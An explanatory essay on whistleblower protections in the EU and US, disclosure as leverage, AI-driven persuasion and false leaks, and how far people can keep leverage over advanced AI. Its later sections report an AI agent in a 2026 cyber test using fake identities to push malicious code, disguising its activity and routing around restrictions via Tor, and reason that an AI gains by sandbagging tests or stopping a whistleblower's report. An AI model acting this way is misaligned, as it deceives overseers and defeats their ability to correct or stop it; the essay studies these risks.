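Whistleblowers in the EU may have less protection in court than on paper. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reports that all 27 member states have passed whistleblower laws, but none fully complies with the Directive. It also mentions a German ruling that limits protection for people who report outside their company. In a guide for AI whistleblowers written before August 2026, Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to bring the strongest protection, although the Directive promises the same protection to people who report to EU bodies. They were unsure whether the Directive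 covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally.

### The OpenAI agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company or lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

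OpenAI had most of the leverage at first, because Kokotajlo would lose a fortune by refusing, while the company would only face one critic. But the agreements themselves were damaging information. Once the public knew about them, enforcing them would have made it harder for OpenAI to recruit researchers and keep public trust. OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the agreements.

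In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The newer American laws would only partly have helped Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general or a federal authority. But a company could still offer money for not talking to the press, as long as the contract exempts regulators. The federal bill covers former staff and lets nobody sign away its protections, but it also protects only reports made to the government or within the company.

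European law comes closer to protecting disclosure. Under the Directive, no agreement can waive a whistleblower's rights, including the right to go public when its conditions are met. A European researcher who signed such an agreement could still lawfully publish evidence that a company was breaking the AI Act in a way that put people in imminent danger. A general warning about where the technology was heading would probably not qualify.

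### Too few people, too few dangers

Critics of SB 53 say it protects too few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains the company's computers and happens to find a falsified safety test is not covered, nor is an outside contractor.

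This part of the law also covers disclosures about only a narrow range of dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

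Defenders of SB 53 can point out that it also creates duties, which turn some dangers into legal violations. It bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also preserves the older state law that protects any employee who reports a violation. The engineer who finds the falsified test may therefore be protected if the company misled the public about what the test showed. Staff can safely report more when their company promises more in its framework, but this also gives the company a reason to promise less.

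In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law but credits it with requiring companies to tell staff about their rights and large companies to run an anonymous internal channel. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a whole as a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for stronger rules. That is a reasonable defence of the law's reporting duties, but it doesn't help an employee who needs protection before the stronger rules arrive.

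Many dangers still break no law. American companies have no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had got past internal controls and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that current law leaves it unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have been protected.

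The federal bill would help her because it covers any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. Congress has used this standard for government employees for decades. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says the bill leaves out some contractors who test models, and staff who report breaches of state AI laws. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

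### Proving retaliation

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation. An outsider can't tell which account is true, and other employees may decide not to risk raising objections.

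Lawmakers have responded by shifting more of the burden of proof to employers. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the action taken against her. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The Directive goes further by requiring the employee to show only that she made a report and suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it had good grounds for its action.

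These rules protect anonymous whistleblowers less well. An employer accused of retaliation can say it didn't know who made the report. The Directive covers anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified, but if a firm identifies one from her writing style and never records its suspicion, it may be able to present her dismissal as routine. A very capable opponent could also prepare a convincing file of complaints about her work in an afternoon.

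California's law could also help an employee sooner than the federal bill. A California court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. Under the federal bill, the employee would have to wait up to 180 days for the Department of Labor before going to court.

### What a second country adds

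A government can order a newspaper in its own territory to hand over or destroy a file, but its orders don't bind a regulator or newspaper abroad, as with the Guardian's copies in New York. Disclosing in a second country also gives the evidence another chance of reaching someone who will act. Suppose regulators in three countries each have a 40 percent chance of acting on a report, independently of each other. The chance that at least one acts is 78 percent, or 64 percent if the opponent has captured one of them.

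Penalties also vary. A breach of California's SB 53 costs at most $1 million, while the EU could fine a company with worldwide sales of €10 billion up to €300 million. A threat to report such a company to EU regulators may therefore carry far more weight than a threat to report it in California.

Whistleblowers who report to a regulator in another country often aren't protected from retaliation. The EU's AI Office will read a report from an engineer in San Francisco and can investigate her employer if it sells in Europe, but according to AIWI, European protection against retaliation applies only to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 won't protect her either, because its list of recipients doesn't include foreign regulators. American agencies likewise accept tips from overseas but have little power to protect the people who send them, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower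 tool* notes.

Trade secret law has a similar gap. In Europe, revealing a trade secret is lawful if it was necessary to expose a breach covered by the Directive. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal one in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation. The Act does not list foreign officials. Someone who lawfully reports a file in one country can therefore be sued for reporting it in another.

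Disclosures of state secrets have even less protection. The Directive does not affect national rules on classified information. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. These channels are therefore weakest when the opponent is an intelligence agency or a company working for one.

Governments can also ask a foreign police force to question a holder or search a home, and they can request extradition. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which helps someone whose disclosure was lawful where she lives, unless she broke into a computer to get the evidence. The Directive doesn't excuse that either. Even an unsuccessful extradition request can do great harm, as Assange's 62 months in custody show.

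The employee would probably do better to send the evidence to two friendly countries whose courts are independent of each other and of the firm. Evidence held in countries that rarely cooperate would be harder to suppress, but a government hostile to her own may want it for itself, and sending it there could expose her to an espionage charge.

### Reporting and extortion

Whistleblower law protects people who report. Someone who threatens disclosure is instead offering not to report in return for something, which can be a crime even if all the evidence is true.

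Section 873 of title 18 of the US Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to a year in prison, to demand or receive money or any "other valuable thing" under a threat of reporting a federal crime, or in return for not reporting one. It has no exception for true accusations. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court likewise held that a lawyer's threats to accuse a man of crimes unless he made a large payment were extortion, whether or not the man had committed the crimes.

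Only some conditional threats are crimes. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the person making it has no plausible claim of right to what she demands. A customer may lawfully threaten to complain to a consumer bureau unless a manufacturer honours its warranty. New York law gives a defence to people who threaten someone with a criminal charge they reasonably believe to be true, if their only purpose is to make that person put right the wrong in question. Under English law, the test is whether the person believed that she had reasonable grounds for her demand and that the threat was a proper way to enforce it.

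The employee's position therefore depends mainly on what she asks for:

- **"Repeat the brake test, or I will report it."** This is probably lawful, since she asks the firm only to correct the wrong she would report. The Illinois act even amends the state's older Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against an employee for "threatening to disclose" a breach of the AI law in good faith.
- **"Pay me $200,000, or I will report it."** This is a crime in most places.
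- **"Keep me on, or I will report it."** This is the hardest to classify. She has a right not to lose her job for reporting, but no right to keep it through an ordinary round of redundancies. A court might well regard a guaranteed job as a valuable thing.

The tenant's threat is also of the third kind. Many American states forbid landlords from evicting tenants for complaining to an inspector, so she would be safer complaining first than offering to keep quiet in exchange for the flat.

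Under the Directive, other law governs liability for acts that are not necessary to reveal a breach, so the Directive doesn't settle these questions. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it would not cover extortion. Anyone who knowingly kept a share of a secret to support an unlawful demand could also face charges, which would make trustworthy holders harder to recruit.

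Whistleblower laws that void gagging contracts also weaken such bargains, because an employee who can't bind herself to silence can take the firm's concession and still go to the regulator the next day. These laws protect people like Kokotajlo from pressure to stay quiet, but they take away the employee's ability to commit, which Schelling called the power to make a promise.

A person with evidence against a firm can lawfully earn money by giving it to the state. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the US Justice Department pays some informants part of the assets it confiscates because of their reports, provided they took no part in the crime and the government did not already know about it. This makes informants more expensive to bribe. If an informant has a 30 percent chance of receiving $5 million and cares only about money, the firm must offer her more than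 $1.5 million to stay silent. But the prospect of payment also makes her more likely to report without warning the firm, which would leave it no chance to bargain.

### Reaching an AI system through its developer

All these laws apply to companies and officials. An AI system has no salary or liberty that a court could take away, and it doesn't pay its developer's fines. But an employee can report what it does. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator can then put pressure on the developer, which can restrict, retrain or switch off the model.

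A whistleblower's report can threaten an AI system much more than the company that owns it. A $1 million fine would matter little to either, but an order to withdraw a model might remove just one of the company's products while preventing the system from achieving any of its goals. A system that understood this would have a reason either to behave well or to prevent the report.

A highly capable AI system might be well placed to stop a disclosure. The anonymous internal channel that California requires will often run on the developer's computers, where the model may already be reading email and writing code. An employee who suspects the model should take her evidence straight to the attorney general, preferably on paper. If the system has already copied itself to machines that the developer doesn't control, the company may be unable to obey a regulator's order to switch it off.

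## Will people believe a disclosure and act on it?

An opponent that fails to stop a release can still make it ineffective. The memo about the brake test hurts the firm only if people find it, believe it and act on it. The firm can try to block the memo, make it tedious to reach, bury it under other material, or deny that it is genuine. It can do any of this without finding anyone who holds a copy, and it can start after the memo is out.

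### Blocking, slowing and burying

Research on China by the political scientist Margaret Roberts suggests that censorship can still work when people can look up incriminating information about almost anyone in power. Many scholars had expected otherwise, she notes in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014). In testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, she sorted the Chinese government's methods into three groups: threatening people with punishment (fear), making information harder to reach or pass on (friction), and distracting readers or diluting what they find (flooding).

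Blocking is the extreme form of friction. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts says the messaging app WeChat may not deliver a picture if its hash matches one in a database of forbidden images. A filter that looks for exact matches misses a copy with one altered pixel. An AI model that read every message could recognise a leaked memo even after someone had reworded it.

Most Chinese censorship leaves gaps that a determined reader can get through. A summary of Roberts's book *Censored* describes it as a tax on information, because getting the information takes extra time, money and inconvenience, and says the gaps serve the government better than a perfect barrier would. Suppose 40,000 people would read the memo if it were one click away. If a slow connection, a broken link and a login page each turn away half of the people who reach it, only 5,000 will read the memo.

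Those 5,000 probably include the journalists and officials who want the memo most, so slowing access does more to prevent a public scandal than to keep evidence from a regulator. It is also hard to notice. Readers who give up on a slow page don't learn that somebody wants to hide it, as they would if the page were blocked. Roberts makes a similar point about friction and flooding in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell.

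A firm can also bury a disclosure made to officials. Suppose an employee emails an inspector who can read 50 complaints a day, and the firm has an AI model send 10,000 plausible complaints about other companies in the same week. If the inspector reads them in random order, the chance of reaching the employee's complaint within 22 working days is 11 percent. The inspector could use AI to sort the complaints, but then the firm only has to fool the sorting program.

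Some opponents can use these methods more effectively than others. A state can filter a whole country's internet, while a company can usually interfere only with its own products. An AI system that summarises the news for millions of people could leave the memo out of every summary, and few readers would know anything was missing.

### Calling it a fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by falsely claiming that real evidence is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Participants read or watched a real story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw an invented reply that dismissed the story as misinformation,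 either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true nowadays or by blaming political opponents.

When the politician denied a written story, the first kind of denial raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of readers who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Opposition fell somewhat even among supporters of the other party.

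Denial mostly failed against video. It raised support in only one of four tests, when the politician blamed opponents just after the November 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest this was because partisan feeling was strong at the time, or because more people had heard of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos of things that never happened.

A later experiment found that politicians can limit the damage from a real video by calling it fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim but about 3.0 after an apology.

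The German experiment was small, most participants were students, and nobody saw the clip without a reply. An apology confirms that the clip is real, so part of the gap may come from the damage done by apologising. Only about a sixth of the advantage came from participants becoming more suspicious of the video. But Grohmann and colleagues ran the experiment in early 2024, and AI video has improved a great deal since, so it would be unwise to rely on the earlier finding that people trust what they see.

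For the employee, the number of people who believe the memo matters more than the firm's popularity. Schiff and colleagues asked directly in only one experiment whether the politician had really made the remark. In that experiment, 44 percent of readers believed it when there was no reply, and about 36 percent believed it after a denial. Their earlier, vaguer questions showed no clear effect on belief.

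Suppose a denial reduces the fourth link, the chance that an audience believes the evidence, by the same proportion. If all five links start at 0.9, the fourth falls to 0.74 and *r* falls from 0.59 to 0.48. With *L* at 100 and *f* at 0.05, the value of the threat falls from 54 to 43, so one written denial reduces the employee's leverage by about a fifth. But unlike the survey readers, who had no way to check the story, an inspector can demand the original test records. According to *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research, fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend.

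### How far can AI move opinions?

An AI system can argue with each reader separately, instead of issuing one denial to everyone as a politician does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a chat lasting a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with a person. The table shows how far their views moved compared with those of people who had a neutral chat.

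| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The models supplied plenty of facts, a strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had identified as especially effective. They wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

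The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. A firm could therefore answer one genuine memo with dozens of invented claims about how brake tests work, and most readers might not notice.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline may not help the employee much if a regulator decides within a month whether to open an investigation, because the firm needs people to doubt the memo only until then.

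Persuasion can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, AI raised the average donation to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But the conversations' effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so an opponent might talk people out of acting on the memo even if they still believe it is genuine.

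Warnings may help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning that people read before talking to a persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, in earlier research, merely labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect.

### An opponent with many channels

These experiments provide little evidence about an opponent that controls much of what people read. Each participant talked to one persuader about one policy, then went back to their usual newspapers and friends. Most studies measure opinions right after a single conversation, as *Talk2AI* (2026) points out. Its dataset covers four weeks of conversations, but each participant still talked to one chatbot about one topic.

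The experiments could overstate what such an opponent can do, because few people would spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger unless they were paid. They could also greatly understate it, because people usually judge a surprising claim by checking whether other sources agree, and an opponent that controls those sources can make them support its side.

Suppose a reader thinks the memo is 80 percent likely to be genuine. She then sees a report calling it a forgery, and she thinks such a report is twice as likely if the memo is forged as if it is genuine. One report lowers her estimate to 67 percent. Three reports lower it to 33 percent if she believes the outlets are independent. If one firm wrote all three, her estimate should still be 67 percent.

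Some opponents already combine methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ChatGPT user's account of Chinese operations against dissidents, which included filing abusive complaints about critics' social media accounts, posting in bulk, forging documents and impersonating American officials. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of this account. No experiment has shown how well such a combination works on people who have genuine evidence in front of them.

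### False leaks

An opponent can also make real leaks less believable by producing false ones. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives more detail.

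In one fake recording, which appeared in May during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at 5 out of 6. Most campaigns OpenAI tracks score 1 or 2.

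The operators also ran a supposed research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The centre may have mattered more than the AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those spread through fake social media accounts. OpenAI said the operations closely resembled those from before AI.

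Bolivia's denial was true. But a government caught in a real scandal would issue much the same denial, and readers who have seen several false leaks have reason to believe it. Suppose a newspaper's checks pass 95 percent of genuine leaks and 20 percent of forgeries. If half the leaks it receives are genuine, a leak that passes is 83 percent likely to be real. If an opponent sends so many forgeries that only one leak in twenty is genuine, that likelihood drops to 20 percent, even though the newspaper checks just as carefully.

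The firm could do this on a small scale. It might anonymously leak a crude forgery about its own brakes, expose it a week later, and then dismiss the real memo as another forgery. It could also slip one forged page to someone collecting evidence, so that exposing the page discredits the whole file. OpenAI's report shows that false leaks can spread, but not how much they damaged trust in real ones.

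### Proving date and origin

Before she releases anything, the employee can prepare for a denial by publishing a hash of the memo in a place that fixes the date, such as a blockchain or a printed newspaper. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing hashes in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, where nobody could quietly change them later.

A dated hash shows that the memo existed by that date, but not that it is true. Someone could hash a forged memo, and the firm could hash a falsified test report on the day it writes it. The date is most useful when the memo contains something an outsider could not have known at the time. If she publishes the hash in March and the brakes start failing in June, the firm can't easily claim that someone invented the memo in response.

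Even then, a forger could publish hashes of a thousand memos and reveal only the one that events happened to support. The employee could avoid this suspicion by giving a single hash to a newspaper in advance, since the editor could confirm that she hadn't submitted any others.

A digital signature is better evidence of where a document came from, because it proves that somebody with a particular private key signed this exact file. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails from the account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and some Democrats suggested that the emails had been doctored. The security researcher Robert Graham checked the signature that the sender's mail server had automatically added to one disputed message and found that it was valid.

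A valid signature doesn't prove that the email's contents are true, and it is only as trustworthy as the key. The firm could publish an old signing key and then argue that anybody might have forged its emails. The employee can rebut that argument if she published a hash of the signed email before the key became public. But neither the signature nor the hash helps if an opponent had stolen the key by then or could calculate it.

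Some cameras now sign each photograph or video as they record it, and editing software can add a signed record of later changes. The record shows which device produced the image and what happened to it afterwards. It can't show that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen or of a staged accident. The signing is also not always reliable. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken.

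The tenant could safely use such a camera because the landlord already knows who she is. The employee would face more risk, since the record might identify her phone. Many websites also strip the record from uploaded pictures, so a missing record doesn't mean an image is fake.

### Several newsrooms

None of these methods can establish that the brakes failed. To do that, somebody has to talk to engineers, compare the memo with other records and ask the firm for its side. If several newspapers do this independently, their agreement is much stronger evidence than one newspaper's finding. In the earlier example, where only one leak in twenty was genuine, a leak that passed one newspaper's checks was 20 percent likely to be genuine, and one that passed independent checks at three newspapers would be 85 percent likely.

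However, all three newsrooms will approve a genuine leak only 86 percent of the time. The gain shrinks if they all use the same program to detect forgeries or consult the same outside expert. Each additional newsroom also gives the opponent another chance to learn about the memo before publication.

A source should therefore choose newsrooms that differ in country, owners and software, and at least one of them should send a reporter to meet witnesses in person. A room full of engineers would be much harder for an AI opponent to fake than a document, though it could still try to persuade the engineers to keep quiet.

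### From belief to action

People can all believe a disclosure and still do nothing because each is waiting for the others. Suppose the firm has five directors, and removing the chief executive takes three votes. A director who votes for removal and loses will be forced out, so each will vote for it only if she thinks the vote is at least 60 percent likely to succeed. The employee emails the memo privately to each director, and all five believe it.

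Each director knows only about her own copy. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that each colleague has read the memo and will vote for removal, she puts the chance that at least two of the other four will join her at 35 percent. She keeps quiet, and so do the others. If the memo instead appears on the front page of a national newspaper, each director knows that the others have seen it and that they know she has seen it. Publication may therefore change the vote even though none of them learns anything new about the brakes.

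An opponent can attack this shared knowledge without hiding the memo, by letting everybody read it but showing each reader a discussion in which nobody seems to care. Research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts suggests that Chinese censors make a similar distinction, since they often left criticism of the government alone but deleted posts that might help people act together. If most people got their news from private conversations with AI assistants, they might know as much about the world as before but much less about what everyone else knows.

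A disclosure also has to reach someone who can punish the opponent. On the same day in April 2016, more than 100 news organisations began publishing stories from the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies. Iceland's prime minister, who had once co-owned such a company with his wife, stepped aside within two days, after thousands of people protested outside parliament. The papers also described offshore companies belonging to the family of Ilham Aliyev, the president of Azerbaijan. He is still in office, because neither the voters nor the courts there could remove him.

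It is harder to say who could penalize an AI system. The tenant has the inspector, but she should also show the photographs to her neighbours, because an inspector who knows the whole building has seen them will find it harder to drop the matter.

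## How much leverage can people keep over advanced AI?

A disclosure harms an AI system only if others act on the information. Its operator can switch it off. Its developer can retrain it, which may be as bad for its plans as a shutdown, because the retrained version might no longer pursue the same goals. The companies that provide its computers, bank accounts or internet connection can withdraw them. Rival AI systems that learn what it is doing may work against it or help people do so.

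People's power to shut down an AI system depends on where it runs. A regulator's order to the developer is enough only if the system runs solely on the developer's computers. If copies also run on rented computers in twenty countries, the order reaches only some of them, and the rest keep working until other governments or the rental companies act. Governments and companies would have little leverage over a system that controlled its own chips and power supply.

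### The July 2026 incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the Zero Energy test, has seen a small-scale example of what an AI system can lose through exposure. In July 2026 it was measuring how well AI agents could hack simulated networks. It gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 test runs also acted against real people and organisations.

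The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

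On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the project. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The institute could stop the agents without publicity because it received the alert and controlled the computers. Publication on 4 August mattered more for later agents. The institute said its testers would have to justify giving agents internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment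 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). US Representative Ted Lieu said the findings made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, Forkast reported.

Outside scrutiny can also uncover incidents that nobody has noticed. In late July, Anthropic disclosed three other cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. While gathering records to share with METR, an independent evaluator, it found a fourth case from January. The second link in the chain, the trigger, had failed for about seven months without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

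The consequences for the AI systems were modest. Tests became stricter, but iTnews reported that Mythos 5 was on offer to invited organisations for defensive security work. The incident also provides no evidence on whether fear of exposure deters an AI system, since nobody had threatened to expose the agents.

Later experiments suggest one reason such a threat might fail. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

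An AI system that thinks it is in a test may not expect disclosure to harm it. Suppose a threat would be worth 54 against a system that believed the threat was real, but this system thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the employee, her evidence and the regulator are all simulated. The threat is then worth about 11, which is 20 percent of 54. The system's expected gain from attacking may not shrink in the same way, because solving the challenge counts as success even in a test.

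### How large the cost has to be

Mohseni uses a four-part model to work out how much leverage people would need to stay at least as well off as they were before AI, if the AI did not care about them at all.

1. People and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. If people have a share *x*, their wellbeing is 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands.
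2. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their wellbeing was 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63.
3. AI makes resources more productive. If *s* rises to 10, people reach 0.63 again with only a tenth of the resources. In general, they need a share of 1/*s*.
4. The AI turns the remaining resources into whatever it wants. Without people's cooperation, it could produce only a fraction θ (theta) of its full output. If bargaining failed, people could destroy a further fraction γ (gamma).

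An AI that cares only about its output will give up at most what it would lose without a deal. People can therefore do better than before AI only if

1/*s* < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term on the right is how much the AI depends on people, and the second is the loss they can impose on it. If the AI doesn't need people, θ is 1 and the first term is zero. With *s* at 10, the loss then has to exceed 10 percent of the AI's output.

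A threat to disclose is one way to impose a cost. Suppose a successful disclosure would destroy 30 percent of the AI's output, for instance because governments would shut down some of its data centres. The cost that counts is 30 percent multiplied by *r* − *f*, since the AI will lose something to false releases even if it behaves. Keeping *f* at 0.05 gives:

| Chance that each of the five links holds | *r* − *f* | Cost as a share of the AI's output | Above 10%? |
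|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 16% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 8% | No |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 4% | No |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 1% | No |

This example is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities and Mohseni's model doesn't include release probabilities. But there is little room for failure in it, since each link has to hold about 83 percent of the time for the threat to be enough, even with almost a third of the AI's output at stake.

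This is easier if the AI still partly depends on people. If it would lose 6 percent of its output without them, they only have to impose a loss of 4 percent, and links that hold 80 percent of the time are good enough. This assumes that a tenth of the resources is also enough to keep people working. A threat too weak to protect people on its own can therefore still be worth having while the AI needs them for something.

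People may not get a good agreement even when one is possible. An AI that bargains much better than people may give them only enough to stop them from walking away. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions for an AI that people could not penalize. An agreement that left both sides better off was possible in 62 percent of them, but people got one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

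### Why leverage shrinks

The same damage matters less to a larger AI. Suppose the 30 percent consists of three data centres out of ten. If the AI later builds 90 more, losing those three would be a loss of only 3 percent, which is below the threshold even if the disclosure is certain to work.

A complete shutdown is different because the AI would lose everything, however large it has become. But an AI with a hundred data centres in many countries is much harder to shut down completely, so *r* falls as the AI has more to lose.

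The threshold may also fall if AI keeps making resources more productive for people. If *s* reaches 40, people need only 2.5 percent, and the threat to three data centres is again enough if it is certain to work. Mohseni doubts that these gains can continue forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount of them.

Promises are therefore worth more if people obtain them early. In another part of Mohseni's model, people can stop the AI's development after a first period, which keeps the current agreement in place. They stop if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them. Stopping may leave both sides worse off, since a more capable AI could have made everyone richer. If the AI could bind itself to giving people a set share later, they would stop only when no such share could leave both sides at least as well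 off as stopping would.

Partial alignment doesn't necessarily keep people from stopping AI development wastefully. In one example, alignment ranges from 0, where the AI cares only about its own goal, to 1, where it cares only about people. People stop development wastefully in 65 percent of possible futures when alignment is 0 and in 86 percent when it is 0.8. The share rises because a fairly caring AI gives people such a good agreement now that they have more to lose by letting it grow. The waste disappears only once alignment passes about 0.995.

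Any constraint on the AI would have to keep working even if the AI later becomes able to outthink the people who designed it. People would also have to bargain with the AI over the constraint's terms. If they wait until the AI is stronger before asking for an off-switch that it can't disable, they will probably either have to concede more to get it or fail to get it at all.

A rule that stops any highly capable AI also gives such systems a reason to look weak. Suppose an AI values being allowed to continue at 100, and testers have a 30 percent chance of noticing that it is underperforming on purpose. Showing its full ability would certainly get it stopped, so it gains by underperforming as long as it gives up less than 70 in other value by doing so. Even if testers had a 90 percent chance of noticing, it would gain as long as it gave up less than 10.

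An aligned AI has the same incentive to hide its capabilities if it values being allowed to continue, perhaps in order to help people. Mohseni concludes that concealment is not evidence of bad goals. If an employee leaks proof that a system deliberately failed its tests, people learn that the system is more capable than it seemed, but not what its goals are. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to stop an AI on capability alone.

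The July incident raised a similar question. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains much of the improvement, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

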